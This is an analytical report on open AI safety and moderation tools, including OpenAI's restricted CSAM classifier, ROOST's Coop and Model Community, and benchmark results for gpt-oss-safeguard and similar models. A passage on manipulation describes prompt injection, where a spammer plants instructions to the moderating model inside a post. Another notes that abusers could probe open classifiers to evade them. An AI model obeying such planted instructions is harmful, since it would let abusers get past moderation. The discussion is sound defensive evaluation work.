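The strongest reason to keep the weights private is that abusers could test ways around any public classifier unobserved. Someone could also use the scores to steer an image generator towards abuse material. OpenAI can watch for suspicious use of its own service and withdraw access, but it could not recall a model people had downloaded. The approval conditions ROOST describes also make it more likely that someone reviews and reports what the classifier finds.

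François and colleagues argue for publishing documentation and error rates. They reject the idea that secrecy protects children, and cite the consensus in cybersecurity against relying on it. Their argument does not settle whether the model's weights should be released, because an abuser learns far less from a table of error rates than from a working copy of the model.

Open weights would secure a platform's access and let the platform scan images without sending them to another company. Developers with lawful access to suitable data could try to correct the racial gap themselves. A platform outside the United States that reports to its own national hotline might also find it easier to use a model with no requirement to report to NCMEC.

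Outside inspection, often the best reason for openness, matters less here because most researchers cannot legally possess the images they would need to test the model, even if they had its weights. On balance, OpenAI's restriction is reasonable, provided that independent testers can measure the classifier and platforms have an alternative if they lose access. Coop helps provide that alternative, because a platform can also connect Google's service and keep its queues and records if either company withdraws.

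### Privacy

Self-hosting gives less privacy than ROOST sometimes suggests. In its account of Kyodo, ROOST claims that all data used for safety stays within Kyodo's systems, but its diagram shows Coop checking content with OpenAI's Moderation API. Coop's database and records stay on the platform's servers, but any content it sends to an outside detection service leaves them.

Work by Claudia Peersman's team at the University of Bristol, presented in Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind*, points to a wider risk that someone could repurpose the data behind CSAM detection tools in general, for example to analyse private communications or limit free speech. By contrast, Sexton (2026) maintains in *Separating fact from fiction* that the technology cannot enable mass surveillance and does not break encryption. Sexton is the technology chief of the Internet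 Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reports of child abuse images.

Sexton is right about encryption as far as Coop is concerned. Coop sees only what a platform sends it, and a platform that cannot read its users' messages can send only the messages that users report. The claim about surveillance is too strong. Coop can match uploads against any list of hashes that its operator loads, and the method does not limit the list to abuse images. A government that controlled a platform could load hashes of political images instead. Protection against this comes from the law and whoever runs the platform.

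### The study of detection accuracy

On 10 November 2026, ROOST announced research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, with Rebecca Portnoff as its first Scientific Fellow. The research is overdue because platforms have used these tools for years, yet François and colleagues wrote in April that "no one can say how well those algorithms work". They counted fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new CSAM. Thorn's and Google's account for most of the use that platforms have disclosed.

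REPHRAIN, a British research centre, assessed five government-funded prototypes for use with encrypted services. Its *Evaluation Report* describes this as the first independent, public evaluation of its kind that the centre knew of. But results for prototypes don't show how often the commercial products miss abuse or flag an innocent family photograph. Without those rates, a platform is largely guessing when it sets a threshold or decides how many moderators it needs. François and colleagues report that organisations routinely give up on child-safety tools because they cannot evaluate them or work out how to integrate them.

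They propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their models for testing on the set and get back error rates for each type of image and group of children, without handling the images. This would give platforms comparable figures while keeping the models' weights private.

Portnoff has the right experience for the job. Her team at Thorn built machine learning to defend children from sexual abuse, she told Forensic Focus in *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn*. But Thorn supplies one of the leading classifiers, and Google and OpenAI, which make two others, are founding partners of ROOST. Publishing the test method before the results would make it harder for these connections to influence the outcome. A fair comparison should also include images from more than one source. OpenAI trained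 its classifier on NCMEC's data, so a test that used only NCMEC's images could overstate its accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers developed on Britain's national database of abuse images to perform differently.

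## gpt-oss-safeguard and the other open safety models

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety model that labels text according to whatever policy a platform supplies. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download it for free under the Apache 2.0 licence, whereas OpenAI released its narrower CSAM classifier a year later to approved applicants only. ROOST helped OpenAI prepare the gpt-oss-safeguard release and launched the ROOST Model Community on the same day.

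### A written policy instead of labelled examples

gpt-oss-safeguard takes the written policy together with each post it classifies, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It reasons in text about how the policy applies, then gives a decision. An ordinary classifier instead learns what forbidden posts have in common from thousands of posts that people have marked as allowed or forbidden. It never receives the policy itself, so its developers have to train it again if the policy changes.

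Suppose a gaming forum bans posts that offer or ask for cheats but lets players complain about cheaters. One member asks whether anyone has an aimbot that still works after the latest update, and another writes that aimbots have ruined the game. The model should flag the first post and allow the second, although both mention aimbots. If the forum later allows cheats in single-player mode, a moderator adds a sentence to the policy, and the model applies the new rule to the next post.

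The method is useful for platforms with unusual rules and for new kinds of abuse for which nobody has yet collected enough examples. OpenAI developed it for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, where it used reinforcement learning to teach a model to apply policies in general. OpenAI gave the model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

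ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as an open release of a moderation model that OpenAI's products already use. OpenAI says, more modestly, that its products use Safety Reasoner and that gpt-oss-safeguard is a public version of the same approach, built on the company's open gpt-oss models.

OpenAI built and trained the model. ROOST spent months helping to work out what developers needed, test the model and write the documentation. The companies Discord, SafetyKit and Tomoro also tried early versions.

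### Applying many rules at once

OpenAI published its test results in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest test, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its answer was right under all of them. The larger version did this in 46.3% of cases and the smaller in 43.6%. The general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2% and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b 32.5%, so the safety training helped. OpenAI's internal model, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%.

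*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but more demanding test. The researchers, from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, used language models to write 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, with three policies for each. The model being tested must list exactly which rules a conversation breaks, typically about six.

The easiest policies have about 16 rules that a model can apply separately. The mid-level policies have about 29, including exceptions and rules that apply only under certain conditions. The hardest policies define their own invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on familiar ideas of what is harmful.

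The table gives the share of cases in which a model found the exact set of broken rules.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
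| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the ten general models on whole policies, though Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact set slightly more often at the easiest and hardest levels. gpt-oss-safeguard kept up reasonably well when rules were independent but almost always failed when they depended on one another. This matters because real policies are full of exceptions, such as the one the gaming forum makes for single-player cheats.

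The model did far better when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and set out the relevant parts of the policy. It can evidently apply a rule, but it struggles to work out how a long list of rules fits together. A platform could get some of this benefit by splitting its policy into short pieces, but with 29 rules, that could mean 29 calls to the model for each conversation.

The scores do not predict how often the model would be wrong on a live forum. A model that finds five of the six rules a post breaks gets no credit, but a moderator may only need to know that the post breaks at least one. The answer key also came from a majority vote among language models and may contain errors, although human experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of its answers.

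### Precision and recall

Platforms usually want to know a model's recall, the share of rule-breaking posts it catches, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 hand-labelled Bluesky posts. It includes 1,000 posts chosen at random, of which 27 broke Bluesky's rules. Google's Gemma 4, a general-purpose open-weights model, caught 18 of the 27 when given the full policy (a recall of 0.67). It flagged about 43 posts in all, and about 25 of them did not break the rules (a precision of 0.42).

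Researchers often combine the two measures into one number, the F1 score, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Gemma 4 scored 0.52 here. On a set of moderation examples that OpenAI released in 2022, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9%, against 79.8% for gpt-5-thinking. On ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to a chatbot, the larger version scored 79.3%, the smaller 79.9%, and gpt-5-thinking 81.0%. The larger version had no advantage in either test, so a platform with a simple policy might as well start with the smaller one.

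In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) reported less flattering results for gpt-oss-safeguard. Across eight sets of test cases, mostly attacks on chatbots and harmful replies, the smaller version averaged an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b with a simple prompt and 0.84 for WildGuard, a conventional safety classifier. The researchers were promoting a rival system, so their results call for some caution. On their ToxicChat sample, gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 0.32, against about 0.80 in OpenAI's test. No system they tried scored above 0.58 on that sample, so the choice of examples, labels and policy probably explains much of the gap.

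Majumdar and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, but they tested Mistral's Shieldstral, another model that accepts a platform's own policy. On the random posts, it had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.07. It flagged about 340 posts in every thousand, and a moderator would have to open them all to find the some 26 that broke the rules. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, most of which did break the rules, it had an F1 score of 0.91. As with CSAM classifiers, the rarity of abuse largely explains the difference.

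The method may have understated Shieldstral's performance. The researchers asked it ten questions about each post and flagged the post if any answer passed the default threshold, so each post had ten chances to be wrongly flagged. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags but caught somewhat fewer violations. But a general-purpose Mistral model, eight times as large, flagged fewer than 10% of the random posts and caught 88% of the violations. A model sold or shared as a safety tool does not necessarily moderate better than a general one.

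The study also reports that Bluesky's own labels caught only 12% of the violations among the random posts. Those labels came from human moderators and from Hive, a commercial image classifier whose scores AutoMod converted into labels, so the figure does not measure Osprey. The researchers also left out spam, one of the problems Bluesky uses Osprey to fight.

### Cost and other weaknesses

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, particularly on complex risks. It also acknowledges that the model is slow and expensive to run on all content, because it generates reasoning for each decision. OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, recommends the smaller version where speed matters. The larger one fits on a single H100, a high-end data-centre chip that a volunteer forum is unlikely to own.

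OpenAI does not run Safety Reasoner on all its own traffic either. It uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look, and sometimes lets a conversation continue during the check. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's launches.

Figures from Roblox support the point about trained classifiers. Its PII Classifier detects people sharing or asking for personal information, such as a stranger asking a child which school they go to. On an internal test, Roblox reports an F1 score of 90.52% for the second version and 31.87% for Shieldstral. A large lead is unsurprising because Roblox set the test and trained its classifier for exactly this task. But the gap shows that a platform may give up performance by choosing a flexible model for a problem it knows well.

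ROOST promotes the model's written reasoning as an explanation of each decision. OpenAI warns in its technical report that this reasoning can include invented content and may not reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. Moderators can use it to find a badly worded rule, but they should not send it to a user as the official reason for a ban.

Users may also try to manipulate the model. In one test, OpenAI told each model not to say a certain phrase, then tried to trick it into saying it. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, against 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI considers such weaknesses less important because platforms should use the model internally, not as a chatbot. That is only partly reassuring, because the model still reads users' posts, and a spammer can put instructions to it in a post. The test does not show how often this would work in moderation,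 so a platform should find out before it lets the model remove posts unsupervised.

gpt-oss-safeguard's performance in languages other than English is also uncertain. OpenAI tested it on translated exam questions, not moderation decisions. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger version answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish but only 60.2% in Yoruba.

### Smaller and more specialised models

Five other organisations added models to the Model Community between May and October 2026. The table lists their main contributions in the order they joined.

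| Model | What it checks | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B (Zentropi) | Text, against the platform's policy | Yes or no |
| Suicide Prevention Guardrail (Mila) | Chatbot replies that encourage or assist suicide | A flag, with an adjustable threshold |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | Text and images, one question at a time | The probability that the answer is yes |
| Sentinel (Roblox) | A user's recent messages, for patterns such as grooming | Cases for investigators |
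| PolicyLM (Musubi) | Live chat, against the platform's policy | A score from 0 to 1 for each category |

CoPE-B, Shieldstral and PolicyLM all apply a platform's own policy, but save time by answering without written reasoning. ROOST found that CoPE-B took less than a second per item on ordinary graphics chips, even with a long policy. PolicyLM has only 1.7 billion parameters and scores several categories in one pass, according to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026).

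Speed matters at the scale of a social network. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 checked about 49 posts with images per minute, or roughly 70,000 a day. The researchers collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over ten months, about 3.7 million a day. Checking all of them at that speed would take more than fifty copies of the model running constantly. It makes more sense to use a fast model on everything and send the doubtful cases to a slower one. In *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, Ponak reports that a handful of organisations already combine fast and reasoning models, but does not name them.

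Sentinel is designed to detect grooming, which often consists of messages that look harmless one by one. It compares each message with examples of normal chat and of messages that moderators removed for endangering children. It then adds up weak signals across a user's recent messages and passes suspicious patterns to an investigator.

PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* reports the company's claim that Sentinel's early detection accounted for nearly 70% of its child-endangerment cases. That figure does not show how many innocent users Sentinel flagged. The results also depend on the analysts who investigate, whom Roblox (2025) describes as typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts. A small game studio can download Sentinel, but it must supply its own examples and rely on its own moderators.

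Roblox also contributed the PII Classifier and a model that detects abuse in voice chat across 30 languages. Unlike most open safety models, the voice model can process audio.

Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, has a closer relationship with ROOST than the companies do. The two signed a partnership at a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris in late May 2026. According to Mila (2026), they will start with young people's safety and later work on violent extremism and child sexual exploitation. The partnership's first result, a test version of the Suicide Prevention Guardrail, came out on 9 July.

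The guardrail is small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. It checks each chatbot reply separately and ignores what the user wrote, so it may miss danger that builds up over a long conversation. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 artificial examples and recall of about 0.89 on a smaller, handmade set of indirect and coded cases. The second result is more informative because the model also learned from artificial examples and would naturally do well on similar ones. ROOST acknowledges that the developers still need to confirm that it works on real chatbot replies.

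### ROOST's contribution

Most of these models would have existed without ROOST. Roblox published Sentinel in August 2025, and its PII Classifier followed that November (Roblox, 2025). Mistral built Shieldstral to screen its own training data and the prompts and responses in its product Vibe. ROOST has a stronger claim to credit for Mila's guardrail, which the partners released jointly, and for its preparatory work on gpt-oss-safeguard.

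ROOST has made some of the models easier to use outside the companies that built them. It reports that Roblox packaged Sentinel 2.0 for simpler installation after feedback from the ROOST community. Roblox also added a way for platforms to tune Sentinel on their own labelled data, and reviewers can now see why a case appeared. These changes matter to companies without Roblox's internal systems.

The Model Community also shares "policy packs", ready-made policies that a platform can adapt. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced a pack on risks such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. OpenAI cautions that the pack does not include all of its internal policies. The Christchurch Call Foundation contributed a pack on terrorist and violent extremist content.

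This may be ROOST's most useful addition, because wording has a large effect on results and few small platforms have anyone who can write detailed rules from scratch. Majumdar and colleagues found that, compared with short definitions, detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that general models flagged and improved F1 scores by up to 25%.

ROOST also brings practitioners and developers together. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes a hackathon in San Francisco in December 2025 with 75 participants. One project examined which controversial statements gpt-oss-safeguard approved of when it had no policy. Another tested non-English policies for humanitarian work. ROOST later published a guide with Musubi on choosing and combining models, and planned a workshop where people could try their own policies on several models.

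ROOST has done least on comparable testing. In May 2026 it acknowledged that safety teams lacked reliable benchmarks. Ponak explains that part of the difficulty is that a model may score well because its built-in judgment happens to match the test's rules, then fail on a platform with different rules. SafePyramid and ModerationBench are the kind of research ROOST's users need, but outside researchers produced both. A small platform would probably benefit more from a table of error rates for all the community's models, tested on the same content and policies, than from another model.

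There is little evidence of how widely platforms use the models. Chang and colleagues counted over 40,000 monthly downloads of gpt-oss-safeguard in December 2025. The larger version's download page later showed 5,595 downloads for a month, though the earlier count may have included both sizes. Downloads are a poor measure of use because a company may download a model repeatedly or never deploy it.

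### Screening AI systems

These models bring ROOST closer to the safety of AI systems themselves than Osprey or Coop does. Mila's guardrail checks only chatbot replies, and Mistral designed Shieldstral mainly to screen the inputs and outputs of AI models. OpenAI also recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for this. In its own products, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to review material on biology and self-harm, so the underlying method is already part of frontier AI safety. A developer could give the open version a policy against helping with biological weapons and block any reply that breaks it.

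Such a filter is only one layer of protection. It does not reveal whether the chatbot has dangerous knowledge or remove that knowledge. Someone who runs an open-weights chatbot on their own computer can leave the filter out. SafePyramid used conversations with chatbots, so its results also suggest gpt-oss-safeguard would be unreliable with a complicated policy.

The models are better suited to a company that runs a chatbot for teenagers and wants to stop it from giving harmful advice to vulnerable users. The company can check each reply before the user sees it. Mila warns in its July announcement that the guardrail does not replace crisis support, professional care or human review.
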